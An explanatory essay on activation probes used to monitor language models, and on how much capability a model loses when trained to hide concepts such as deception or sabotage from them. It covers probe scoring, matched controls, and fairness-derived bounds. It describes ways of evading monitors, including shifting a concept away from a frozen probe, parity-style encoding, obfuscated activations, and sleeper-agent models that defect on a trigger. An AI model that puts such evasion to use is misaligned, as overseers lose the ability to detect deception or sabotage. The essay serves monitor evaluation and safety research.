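# What a language model loses in capability when it hides from probes on its activations

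## Activations, probes and how detection is scored

An activation monitor reads a language model's internal states while the model runs and outputs a score for some concept, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack. It complements the more familiar monitors that read only the model's input and output text. An activation monitor loses its value if the model can do the same work with internal states that no longer reveal the concept. Few studies have directly measured whether a model loses capability when it hides the concept this way.

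### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a series of layers (80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B). Each layer uses a token's vector and those of earlier tokens to compute an update, then adds it to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream. The model uses the last token's vector after the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

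An activation is the vector at a given layer for a given token, usually written *h*. In a large model it has thousands of components. A conversation of 500 tokens in an 80-layer model yields 40,000 activations. The model already computes them to write its reply, so a monitor that reads them adds very little computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that this kind of monitor uses six orders of magnitude less computation than medium-sized language models that perform comparably by reading the text.

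An activation's components carry no labels, but a concept like "this request is dangerous" is often easy to find among them. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in the space of vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces this idea to a 2013 finding about early word models: the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so gender corresponds to a direction. Researchers have since reported directions for many other concepts, including sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and political leaning. If a concept lies along a direction, a weighted sum of the components measures how far an activation extends in that direction.

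Part of the explanation is that the model's last step is a set of weighted sums. The model scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's vector. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours activations from which weighted sums can extract the relevant information. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves a version of this for a simplified mathematical model of text, in which hidden concepts govern what comes next. But Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only the last layer, while experiments find the clearest directions around the middle layers (layer 15 of 28 in one broad test that included truthfulness and sycophancy). There is no settled explanation for why the directions are clearest there.

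Whether a weighted sum can read a concept also depends on how researchers define the concept. The survey describes an experiment by Nanda and others on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Weighted sums could tell black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but they could tell the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's 99% of the time. Converting one label to the other requires flipping the answer on every second move, which a weighted sum cannot do. Some concepts have no single direction. Several models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues conclude that one can say whether a concept is linearly represented only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. This seems right, and it makes results from one model weak evidence about another.

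### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a way to study what the intermediate layers of a network contain. The formula is short:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each component of the activation, and *b* is a constant. For a toy activation with three components, *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), weights *w* = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and *b* = −0.5, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1. Developers often pass the score through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which converts it to a number between 0 and 1 that they can treat as a probability. A score of 1 becomes about 0.73.

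To set the probe's weights, a developer collects texts labelled by whether they contain the concept, runs them through the model, and stores the activations at a chosen layer. An optimiser then adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy, which is −log(*p*) when the concept is present and −log(1 − *p*) when it is absent, where *p* is the probe's probability that the concept is present. This penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Training the probe does not change the language model. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write high-stakes conversations, such as someone alarmed about negligence on a construction site, and low-stakes ones, such as someone arguing about where to have dinner. They then trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, a layer they chose by cross-validation.

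Because labels usually apply to a whole conversation and activations to single tokens, the developer also has to merge many scores into one. McKenzie and colleagues got good results from averaging over all tokens and poor results from using the last token alone. But an average can hide a short harmful passage in a long document, so Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, turned to designs that keep the highest-scoring token or short window. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, train their probes on scores averaged over a sliding window, so that a single token with an unusually high score cannot flag an entire exchange.

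Deception is harder to probe for than dangerous subject matter because labelled examples of real deception are scarce. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* instead used models that the company had built to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to defect on certain requests, such as coding questions, when it gave 2024. The probe separated the coding questions that would trigger a defection from questions on other subjects. The models answered those other questions normally in either year, and the probe did not separate the 2023 versions from the 2024 ones. So the probe was tracking something closer to the coming defection than to the date. Deception that nobody planted might produce a weaker signal in the activations.

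### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

The developer picks a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the probe's score exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms, so saying that a probe "detects 90% of deception" means little without knowing how many false alarms it raised. Evaluators therefore usually fix the false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases flagged, and then report recall, the share of true cases caught.

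Suppose a test set holds 1,000 honest conversations and 100 deceptive ones. A false-positive rate of 1% allows ten false alarms. The developer sorts the honest conversations by score, finds that the eleventh highest is 2.3, and sets the threshold there, which leaves ten honest conversations above it. If 60 of the deceptive conversations score above 2.3, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 60%.

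Even with a false positive rate of one percent, most alarms can be false when deception is rare. If the same monitor watches 100,000 conversations, 100 of them deceptive, it catches 60 of the deceptive ones and raises 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in eighteen is real. That is tolerable if an alarm only triggers a second, more careful check, but not if it cuts off the user.

Actual figures are often lower than 60%. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best language model reading the text caught 55%. Yet their preferred probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. AUROC, another common measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. It can be high even when recall at a 1%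 false-positive rate is low, because it averages over all thresholds, including lax ones that no developer would use. Studies of concealment report AUROC, plain accuracy and recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but a fall in one can't be compared directly with a fall in another.

### Detectors beyond the weighted sum

A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. The simplest version multiplies the activation by a table of weights, sets every negative result to zero, and takes a weighted sum of what remains. If it is wide enough, this network can handle the kind of flip that defeats a linear probe in Othello, or pick out an arc of a circle. Attention probes go further by using the activations to determine how much each token counts towards the total. The extra flexibility makes probes less stable. Kramár and colleagues found that probes differing only in their random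 starting weights varied a good deal in quality, especially nonlinear ones, and they recommend training many and keeping the best. Nonlinear probes are a harder test of concealment than linear ones, because a model could scramble a concept so that no weighted sum can detect it but a small network still can.

Some monitors use the features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in place of an activation's raw components. Models appear to represent far more features than an activation has components, which they can do by giving the features directions that are almost at right angles, though this causes some interference between them. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes this as the superposition hypothesis. An SAE is a network meant to separate these features. It reconstructs each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned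 set, sometimes a million, and its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of too many features at once. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical method, which selects the 1, 20 or 100 features whose firing carries the most information about the label and fits an ordinary logistic regression to them. A person can often inspect a feature and name it, which makes SAEs attractive for monitoring, but using them does not seem to improve detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that, with ample and balanced training data, adding SAE-based probes to a pool of standard ones slightly lowered performance.

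Both of these need labelled examples of the concept, whereas a detector of unusual activations needs only a large sample of activations from ordinary, trusted use. From this sample, the developer computes the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the components vary together. The score for a new activation is its distance from the average, adjusted for that normal variation: (*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ). Such a detector can in principle flag a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to label, but it may also flag a rare language or an odd file format, and it will miss deception that produces ordinary-looking activations. To evade it, a model has to keep its activations within the normal range rather than remove one concept from them.

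### Frozen and refitted probes

Developers may fine-tune or update a language model after a probe has been built for it, and they sometimes make the probe's score part of the training objective. A frozen probe keeps its original weights when the model changes, while a refitted probe is trained again on the changed model's activations.

A frozen probe and a refitted probe can give completely different results. Suppose activations have two components, where the first is positive for deceptive text and negative for honest text, and the second is noise. The probe *w* = (1, 0) separates deceptive from honest text perfectly. If further training swaps the components, the frozen probe measures only noise and its recall collapses. The model still holds exactly the same information, and a refitted probe with *w* = (0, 1) recovers all of it. The swap need not harm the model's performance at all, because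 the later layers can adjust to match.

When a frozen probe stops working, the failure alone doesn't show whether the concept has moved within the activations or disappeared from them. If a refitted linear probe also fails, that is better evidence that the concept is gone, though a nonlinear probe might still detect it. (The stricter condition, that no detector of a given class beats a constant guess, is called guardedness.) Refitting takes little compute, but it requires fresh labelled examples of the behaviour from the changed model, which may be the hardest thing to get if the model conceals that behaviour.

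### Present use, and why the cost of escape matters

AI developers now use probes in deployed models. Kramár and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, write that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in the user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes a two-stage system for Fable 5.1, the publicly available version. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and sends anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The system then combines the outputs of the probe and the second model to decide whether to block. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier system with the same two-stage design flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

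The probes in these deployments are meant to catch misuse by users, so they look for dangerous requests and dangerous help from the model. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that training pushed the monitored model to hide from them. Monitoring for deception is harder because the model being monitored may itself be the source of the problem.

The value of such a monitor then depends on how much task performance the model loses by hiding. Suppose a model succeeds at a complex act of sabotage in 70% of attempts when the monitor can read its activations, but in only 20% when it hides them. The monitor doesn't detect the hidden attempts, but it still prevents most of the harm, because the model performs worse when it hides. If the model still succeeds in 70% of attempts after learning to hide, the monitor no longer limits the harm. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*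 reports a roughly similar effect for monitors that read text. Some ways of getting past them cut the guarded model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, from 74% to as low as 32%, while others reduced it less.

That result does not automatically apply to activations. A probe shows that an activation contains information, but not that later layers use it, a distinction Lee and colleagues insist on. If later layers don't use the information the probe detects, the model could drop it and work just as well as before. Capability should fall only if the task depends on that information and the model cannot carry it in another form that the monitor misses.

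## What counts as a capability cost, and what has been measured directly

The capability cost of hiding a concept is the difference between two test scores, and it depends a good deal on which two are compared. The obvious pair is the model's scores before and after it learned to hide. Researchers usually measure the side effects of safety training this way, and call the loss an alignment tax or a safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the score on a general set of tests before safety training minus the score on the same tests after it. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same subtraction to reasoning ability and attributes any drop entirely to the safety training.

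That subtraction is a poor measure of what a model loses by hiding, because a model normally learns to hide through extra training, and extra training changes its scores whether or not it learns to hide anything.

### The matched control

In an invented example, an ordinary model scores 60 out of 100 on a hard task. A developer gives one copy extra training that penalises it whenever a probe detects a particular concept, and this copy then scores 48. Another copy gets the same extra training without the penalty and scores 57.

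| Invented model | Hard task | General benchmark | Monitor's recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 60 | 71 | 60% |
| Control: same extra training, no concealment | 57 | 70 | 58% |
| Concealing model | 48 | 69.5 | 5% |

The before-and-after difference is 12 points, but the control also lost 3 points without hiding anything, so the capability cost is 57 − 48 = 9 points.

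The same error can also hide a loss. If the extra training had taught the model something useful and raised the control's score to 66, a concealing model that still scored 60 would seem to have lost nothing, when concealment had lowered its score by 6 points. Extra training often raises scores. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found moderate to large gains in maths and logic when base models received reasoning training.

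Safety training shows how badly a before-and-after figure can mislead. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a standard set of refusals to harmful requests. Its average score on four benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, an apparent loss of 39 points. When they had the model reword the same refusals in its own style and repeated the training with the same settings, it averaged 48.7%. About three quarters of the apparent loss came from the unfamiliar wording of the training text and had little to do with learning to refuse.

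So the control should be trained on the same data, for the same number of steps, and with the same method as the concealing model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers, damages unrelated abilities more than reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts. *RL's Razor* (2025) suggests this is because the damage grows with how far the model's output probabilities on the new task have moved from the original model's.

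It seems better to match the control on what goes into the training, and to report separately how far each model moves from where it started. If hiding a concept forces a model to move further, the damage from the extra movement is part of the capability loss, and comparing it with a control that moved equally far would leave that damage out.

For a stricter control, a developer could train a second model with the same penalty but shuffle the labels that say which texts contain the concept. The penalty would still interfere with the activations, but it would no longer push them away from the concept. The difference in capability between this model and the one trained with correct labels is then closer to the capability lost by hiding this concept in particular. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes a similar control for a different problem, in which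 one model learns from another's choices. The control trains on the same prompts with the choices shuffled, so any gain it shares with the main model can't come from the particular choices the teacher made. Research on concept erasure uses a related control, which removes a random direction.

### The detection rate

A loss in capability also means little unless we know how well the model hid. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on two different sets of safety data. One set reduced its average reasoning accuracy from 63.4% to 56.3% and its share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 30.8%. The other reduced accuracy to 32.5% but harmful answers to 0.8%, so comparing only the accuracy losses would miss the difference in safety.

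Concealment has the same problem. A model that lowers a monitor's recall from 60% to 50% may well lose nothing, and this wouldn't show that it could get to 5% for free. The definition therefore needs a detection rate in it:

cost at recall *r* = control's score − concealing model's score when the monitor's recall is *r*

The false-positive rate stays fixed throughout. In the invented example, the capability cost is 9 points at 5% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Repeating the measurement at several values of *r* gives a trade-off curve. At full concealment from that monitor, recall is about 1%, because the monitor flags true cases no more often than innocent ones.

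An evaluator should also report the probe's recall on the control. If that had also dropped to 5%, the concealment penalty would explain little of the low recall, and the more likely cause would be that the frozen probe was out of date. The evaluator should therefore say whether the probe was frozen or refitted.

On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a 9-point drop could look like chance or like a clear result, depending on how the evaluator analyses it. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers models that get about half the questions right. If each model takes the test once and the evaluator compares only the totals, the scores must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Both models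 should therefore answer the same questions, several times each.

### The concealed task, everything else, and the computing effort

In the table, the concealing model loses 9 points on the hard task, whose traces it is hiding, and half a point on the general benchmark, which is unrelated to the hidden concept. The first loss is the concealed-task cost, and the second is the general cost.

A model can get worse at subjects related to the knowledge it lacks while getting better at others. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, in an experiment on missing knowledge, which differs from concealment but is a useful comparison. They trained small models on English Wikipedia, leaving the biology articles out of one model's training while keeping the amount of training the same. That model became worse than an unfiltered one at predicting text about medicine,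 chemistry and the environment, but slightly better at culture, geography and history, because more of its training went to those subjects. Testing only general knowledge would have made leaving out biology look like an improvement.

The concealed-task cost affects how much a monitor limits harm from a model that evades it. The general cost matters more for whether ordinary testing would reveal the concealment. A developer would notice if a model lost 15 points on every benchmark and would be unlikely to deploy it, but a loss of half a point probably wouldn't stand out.

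Neither capability cost includes the compute used to train a model to hide. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* makes the same distinction for alignment, separating losses of performance from the labour and compute that go into development. The training compute is used once and doesn't measure how well the finished model works. A model could learn to hide with little compute and be badly damaged, or need a lot of compute and lose no capability.

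Computing at the time of use is different, because a model can sometimes trade it for performance. Leike suggests measuring a loss by the extra computing a model needs to get back to its old score. If it has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the loss is equivalent to 100% extra computing. A concealing model might recover its 9 points by reasoning for twice as long. Evaluators should therefore give it and the control the same computing budget, so that extra computing doesn't hide the loss.

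### Hard cases for the definition

**The model stops doing the monitored behavior.** Suppose the monitor looks for sabotage. On 100 tasks, a control model attempts sabotage every time and succeeds on 57. A model trained against the probe attempts it on only 40 and succeeds on 32. Its score over all tasks is 25 points lower, but its success rate per attempt is higher, at 80% instead of 57%. Neither change is a cost of concealment. On the other 60 tasks the trained model had no sabotage to hide, and the monitor correctly flagged nothing.

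The fairer comparison uses the 40 tasks that both models attempted. If the control succeeded on 34 of them, the capability cost is 2 tasks in 40, or 5 percentage points. This may still understate the cost, because the hiding model may have given up on the tasks where hiding would have hurt its performance most. The evaluator also has to establish what the model did from its outputs and their effects, because a low probe score could mean either that the model has stopped or that it is hiding.

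**The model becomes incoherent.** A model that produces gibberish may well escape a probe. By the formula, it loses 57 points, its entire score on the hard task. That figure is correct, but we can learn very little about hiding from it, because wrecking a model can blind almost any monitor trained to recognise a particular concept. The monitor's value depends on the smallest loss at which a model can reach a given recall. A single training run only puts an upper limit on that loss, since a better method might reach the same recall with a smaller one. This applies to every measured loss, including those of coherent models.

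If the model's score on the general benchmark collapses along with its score on the hard task, the training has probably damaged the model in general. Shilov and colleagues had to rule out the same problem when they used their own method to remove biology knowledge from a model, because poor predictions about biology might just have reflected a poor model. They compared models with equal error on other subjects, and theirs was still worse at biology.

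Evaluators also have to decide how to score garbled answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models that give harmful answers in certain contexts, discards every response that scores 50 or less for coherence before counting the harmful ones. This makes sense for measuring how often a model is malicious, since incoherent answers aren't evidence of malice. In a measurement of capability cost, the same filter would remove some of the failures that should be counted. Incoherent answers should count as task failures, and it would help to report their number separately.

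**The benchmark is too easy.** If the control scores 98 and the concealing model 97.5, concealment may have reduced capability very little, or by much more than the test can measure. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to the highest level anyone has reached and the differences between them are within the noise. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined showed saturation. A benchmark that is saturated for the best models can still be informative about a small one, depending on where the control scores. A very hard test is also a problem, because a control that scores 2 can lose at most 2 points.

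On multiple-choice tests, guessing makes a loss of knowledge look smaller than it is. A model that knows a share *t* of the answers to four-option questions, and guesses the rest at random, will score *t* + (1 − *t*)/4. If the control scores 80% and the concealing model 70%, the control knows about 73% of the answers and the concealing model 60%, so the loss of knowledge is 13 points though the scores differ by only 10. Harmon and colleagues recommend correcting for guesses, and also counting newly wrong and newly right answers separately. On a test of 1,000 questions, a fall of half a point might mean that the model lost 5 correct answers and gained none, or that it lost 80 and gained 75, which is a much bigger change. The half-point fall in the invented table could be either.

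### Two direct findings

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found that evading monitors lowered performance on a complex task, writing SQL code for databases. It calls this loss an "obfuscation tax". In a September preprint, *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) report changes on general benchmarks ranging from −3.4 points on TriviaQA, a trivia test, to +1.7 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths.

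The SQL result and the September figures are compatible because they measure different kinds of loss. The SQL result is a concealed-task cost, a loss on the task whose traces the model was hiding. The September figures are general costs, because answering trivia and school maths questions doesn't depend on the hidden concept. A single model could have a large loss of the first kind and almost none of the second, just as the invented model loses 9 points on the hard task and half a point elsewhere.

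The SQL finding covers only one task, so it doesn't establish why that task was vulnerable or give a basis for predicting the loss on another. The cause might be the task's difficulty, if demanding work leaves a model less room to carry the same information in another form. Or writing SQL might depend on exactly the information that the monitors read, in which case an easier task with the same dependence would also suffer.

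For the September figures, Keenan and colleagues compare their model with the original one, not with a control that received equal training without concealment. The fall of 3.4 points may therefore include damage from the extra training itself, and the gain of 1.7 may hide a small loss from concealment. The gain may also be due to chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and by Wang's rule of thumb, two models that answer each question once and score between 50% and 80% need to differ by 2 to 3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

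The small loss in general capability isn't evidence that the loss on the concealed task is also small, because trivia scores would stay the same even if the model had become useless at the task it was hiding. The SQL result doesn't show that hiding must reduce capability, since a different way of hiding might have reduced it less. Neither result measures how often a model would succeed at deception or sabotage without a monitor detecting it.

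## Why hiding information can force a loss of accuracy

The direct measurements don't settle whether a model has to lose any capability to hide a concept. Theorems from research on fairness and privacy partly answer this question. They concern a system that turns each input into a representation and predicts from that representation alone, while an observer tries to infer a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender, from the same representation. For a language model, the representation is the activations at the monitored layer, the attribute is the monitored concept, and the observer is the monitor.

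### The base-rate bound

In an invented example, a model reads short programs and answers whether each contains a certain flaw. Some of the conversations come from security work, and the monitor looks for signs of this attribute, S. The correct answer, Y, is yes for 80% of the programs in security conversations and 30% of the programs in other conversations. These percentages are the base rates.

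If the activations carry no information about S, then each pattern of activations is equally common in both kinds of conversation. The model computes its answers from those activations, so it must also answer yes at the same rate, *q*, in both.

In each group, the model's error rate is at least the distance between *q* and the base rate. If 80 programs in 100 have the flaw and the model answers yes for 55, at least 25 answers must be wrong, because a set of fully correct answers would contain 80 yeses. With *e*₁ for the error rate in security conversations and *e*₀ for the error rate in the others:

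*e*₁ ≥ |0.8 − *q*| and *e*₀ ≥ |*q* − 0.3|

Wherever *q* lies, its distances from 0.8 and from 0.3 add up to at least 0.5. With *p*₁ and *p*₀ for the base rates, the general form is:

*e*₁ + *e*₀ ≥ |*p*₁ − *p*₀|

Zhao and Gordon proved this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). It holds for every model and training method, since the proof assumes nothing about either. In the example, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 50%, so at least one group has an error rate of 25% or more. If the groups are the same size, the average error is also at least 25%, even if the model could have answered every question correctly without hiding S.

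Monitored behaviour is usually rare, so the groups will seldom be the same size. If only one conversation in 1,000 comes from security work, the model can set *q* to 0.3, answer perfectly in ordinary conversations, and get half of the security programs wrong. Its overall error is then only 0.05%. The bound therefore allows a large loss of accuracy on the concealed task with almost no loss overall. The model could instead stay accurate on the security programs, but it would then get at least half of the ordinary ones wrong, which a developer would notice.

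If the base rates are equal, say 40% in both groups, the bound is zero, and the model can in principle hide S completely and still answer perfectly. At the other extreme, the question is whether the conversation comes from security work, so Y and S are the same and the bound is 1. A model that always answers yes then gets everything right in one group and everything wrong in the other, so its accuracy is 50% if the groups are the same size.

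Hiding S can reduce accuracy even when the base rates are equal. Suppose the correct answer is yes when exactly one of S and some other fact B is true, and B is true half the time in both groups. The base rates are then both 50%, but knowing B alone doesn't help predict the answer. The model can hide S without losing accuracy if its earlier layers have already combined S with B, so that the monitored layer carries only the answer. If the model combines them in later layers, removing S from the monitored layer leaves it guessing. The bound doesn't capture this loss because it ignores where in the network the model combines S with B.

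### When some of the concept still shows

Hiding is rarely complete. Zhao and Gordon also proved a version for partial hiding, in which the bound shrinks by whatever difference between the groups the representation still shows:

*e*₁ + *e*₀ ≥ |*p*₁ − *p*₀| − *A*

Here *A* is the best possible detector's advantage, which is its recall minus its false-positive rate at the threshold where this difference is largest. If the detector catches 30% of security conversations and flags 10% of the others at that threshold, *A* is 0.2, and the error rates in the example must sum to at least 0.3.

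Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, proved a related theorem for people who share data for one purpose and don't want the recipient to infer something else, such as their age:

*e*₁ + *e*₀ ≥ ½ (*d* − √*A*)²

Here *d* is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of correct answers in the two groups. It is 0 when the base rates are equal and 1 when Y and S coincide. The theorem applies when *A* is no larger than *d*². For base rates of 0.8 and 0.3, *d* is about 0.44, so with complete hiding the error rates must sum to at least about 0.1. The simpler bound gives a much stronger minimum of 0.5, but in both bounds the minimum error rises as the detector's advantage falls.

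Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, while hiding another attribute from a detector that trained alongside. With one common method, gradient reversal, at the strongest setting they tabulated, the results were:

| Hidden attribute | Difference in base rates | Income accuracy, before and after | Detector's accuracy, before and after | Accuracy of guessing the commoner value |
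|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 20 points | 85.0%, 83.9% | 74.1%, 67.6% | 67.5% |
| Age over 35 | 23 points | 84.7%, 84.2% | 71.9%, 53.8% | 54.6% |
| College education | 17 points | 84.9%, 85.0% | 70.9%, 55.3% | 54.6% |

The detector ended up little better than guessing, and income accuracy fell by about one point at most. This is consistent with the theorems, because the networks made many mistakes before they hid anything. In the age experiment, the ordinary network got 15.3% of its predictions wrong. Given the sizes of the two age groups, its error rates on them must have added up to at least 28%, more than the 23% minimum that complete hiding requires.

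So the bound sets a minimum for the total error, which isn't the same as the loss of capability. Hiding forces a loss only if the model's error would otherwise be below that minimum. A model that gets 99% of its answers right makes far fewer errors than these income predictors, so a much lower minimum would be enough to force a loss.

In their census experiment, Zhao and Gordon hid gender with increasing pressure. The network predicted different shares of men and women to be high earners, and moderate pressure cut this gap from 18.9 percentage points to 3.2. The minimum sum of the error rates, calculated from the partial-hiding bound with this gap in place of *A*, rose from about 0.01 to 0.165, while the actual sum rose only from 0.275 to 0.295. Ten times as much pressure then cut the gap by a further 0.4 points but raised the actual sum to 0.360. The minimum barely moved, so most of this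 increase probably came from the training method.

A monitor's developer can make hiding more expensive by comparing only cases that have the same correct answer. In the example, one probe might look for S among flawed programs only and another among sound programs only. To defeat both, the model must answer yes for the same share *t* of flawed programs in both kinds of conversation, and for the same share *f* of sound programs. If it also hides S overall, its total rate of yes answers must match too:

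0.8*t* + 0.2*f* = 0.3*t* + 0.7*f*

This gives *t* = *f*, so the model answers yes for sound programs as often as for flawed ones, and its answers don't help tell them apart. With groups of equal size, hiding S overall would still have allowed 75% accuracy. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves this for representations in general whenever the base rates differ. It also proves a version for partial hiding, in which *t* − *f* is at most the sum of the remaining visible differences divided by the difference in base rates. If that sum is 0.1, *t* − *f* can be at most 0.2 in the example. If the base rates differed by only 0.1, the same sum would allow perfect answers.

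### The least-privilege theorem

These bounds concern one chosen attribute. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, asked whether a representation could be useful for its task and reveal nothing else. The name comes from the computer security rule that a program should have only the access it needs. Any useful representation reveals the answer to its task and whatever an observer can infer from that answer, so the researchers counted only what it reveals beyond this.

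They measure both usefulness and leakage by how much the representation multiplies the rate of correct guesses. Suppose guessing the most common answer is right 50% of the time and the representation raises this to 90%, a factor of 1.8. Their theorem implies that, for some other attribute, the representation also multiplies an observer's rate of correct guesses by at least 1.8, even if the observer already knows the answer to the task.

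The theorem assumes that the input never fully determines the answer, as when people disagree about whether a face in a photograph is smiling. If the input does determine the answer, the representation can encode only the answer and leak nothing else. Much of a language model's work, including maths and many coding questions, is closer to this second case. The proof also uses an artificial attribute that records which input the system received, so it gives no reason to expect that deception in particular will leak.

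In their main experiment, Stadler and colleagues trained networks on about 13,000 photographs of faces. They used 12 attributes, such as smiling and gender, both as tasks and as possible leaks. For each task, they found the attribute that leaked most, retrained the network to suppress it, and trained a new detector on the resulting representation. The suppressed attribute leaked less, but another leaked more, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. In a smaller experiment on census records, they used a method meant to hide sensitive information to train a network to predict income. For two of the four attributes they tested, the observer's gain on the attribute still exceeded the network's gain on income.

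When a model hides one concept, related concepts may become easier to read. Monitoring them would help only if they were informative about the hidden concept, in which case that concept wasn't completely hidden. If a model hides deception and the topic of conversation becomes easier to read from its activations, that change doesn't help a monitor detect deception.

### The argument from outputs

A model computes its output from its activations, so the output can't contain information about the input that the activations lack. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies this principle, the data-processing inequality, to language models and summarizes it as "information can only be lost by processing data". If a reader can tell from a reply that it helps with a cyberattack, the activations behind the reply must contain that information. When a probe doesn't find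 it, the activations hold it in a form the probe can't detect.

The argument applies to all the activations at a layer together, because later layers also use the vectors of earlier tokens. A monitor that reads only the last token's vector may therefore miss a concept that the model encodes at an earlier token.

The argument also works better for the content of an output than for the intent behind it. A model that says a bridge is safe may be lying or honestly mistaken, and its words can be the same either way. If nothing in the output distinguishes the two, the argument doesn't guarantee that anything in the activations does. With sabotage, it may eventually be possible to tell from the output what the model did, but perhaps only by examining it closely.

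Language models rarely seem to lose information entirely. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) describes an earlier result that, under mild conditions, a language model's representations contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence. Layers differ only in how easily a detector can extract that information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of information that depends on the observer. For a given class of detectors, usable information is how much the best detector's predictions improve when it can read the representation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives encryption as an example. An encrypted text holds the same information as the original, but a limited observer can't use that information until someone decrypts the text. Computation can therefore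 create usable information even though it can't create information in the ordinary sense.

Something similar could happen in activations. In an invented example, five components are each +1 or −1, and their values are random except that the number of −1s is odd when the model is deceptive and even when it is honest. A detector that reads only four of the components does no better than guessing, while one that counts the −1s in all five is always right. If the model's later layers can do this count, the model loses nothing by storing the concept this way.

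### Monitors are limited detectors

The main objection to applying these bounds to real monitors is that *A* is the advantage of the best possible detector, whereas a developer uses a particular probe, often a frozen one. Zhao and colleagues also state their theorem for all possible classifiers. If the model only moves the concept to components that a frozen probe doesn't read, the probe's advantage drops to 0, but the best detector's can still be 1. The bound in the example is then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the model could still make no errors.

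I think the objection is right that we can't simply infer a loss of capability from a blinded probe. Hiding from a limited class of detectors can require much less than hiding from all of them. Matsui Smola and Smola show that no finite list of tests can establish that two groups have the same distribution, but *d* tests can establish that every linear combination of *d* features has the same average in both. Linear guardedness, in which no linear predictor beats a constant guess, may therefore reduce capability far less than total hiding.

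Part of the argument still holds because the model's own later layers can serve as a detector. An observer could run them on the activations and flag every conversation in which the model answers yes. If the model answers perfectly, this flags 80% of security conversations and 30% of the others, an advantage of 0.5. A model therefore can't answer accurately and also hide S from every detector as powerful as its own later layers. Probes are usually much simpler than those layers, though a refitted nonlinear probe comes closer to matching them than a frozen linear one does.

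Even this guarantee is weak at the thresholds developers use. Suppose the model makes no mistakes and its activations carry only the correct answer. A yes is only about 2.7 times (0.8/0.3) as common in security conversations as in others, so at a 1% false-positive rate the best detector can catch only about 2.7% of security conversations.

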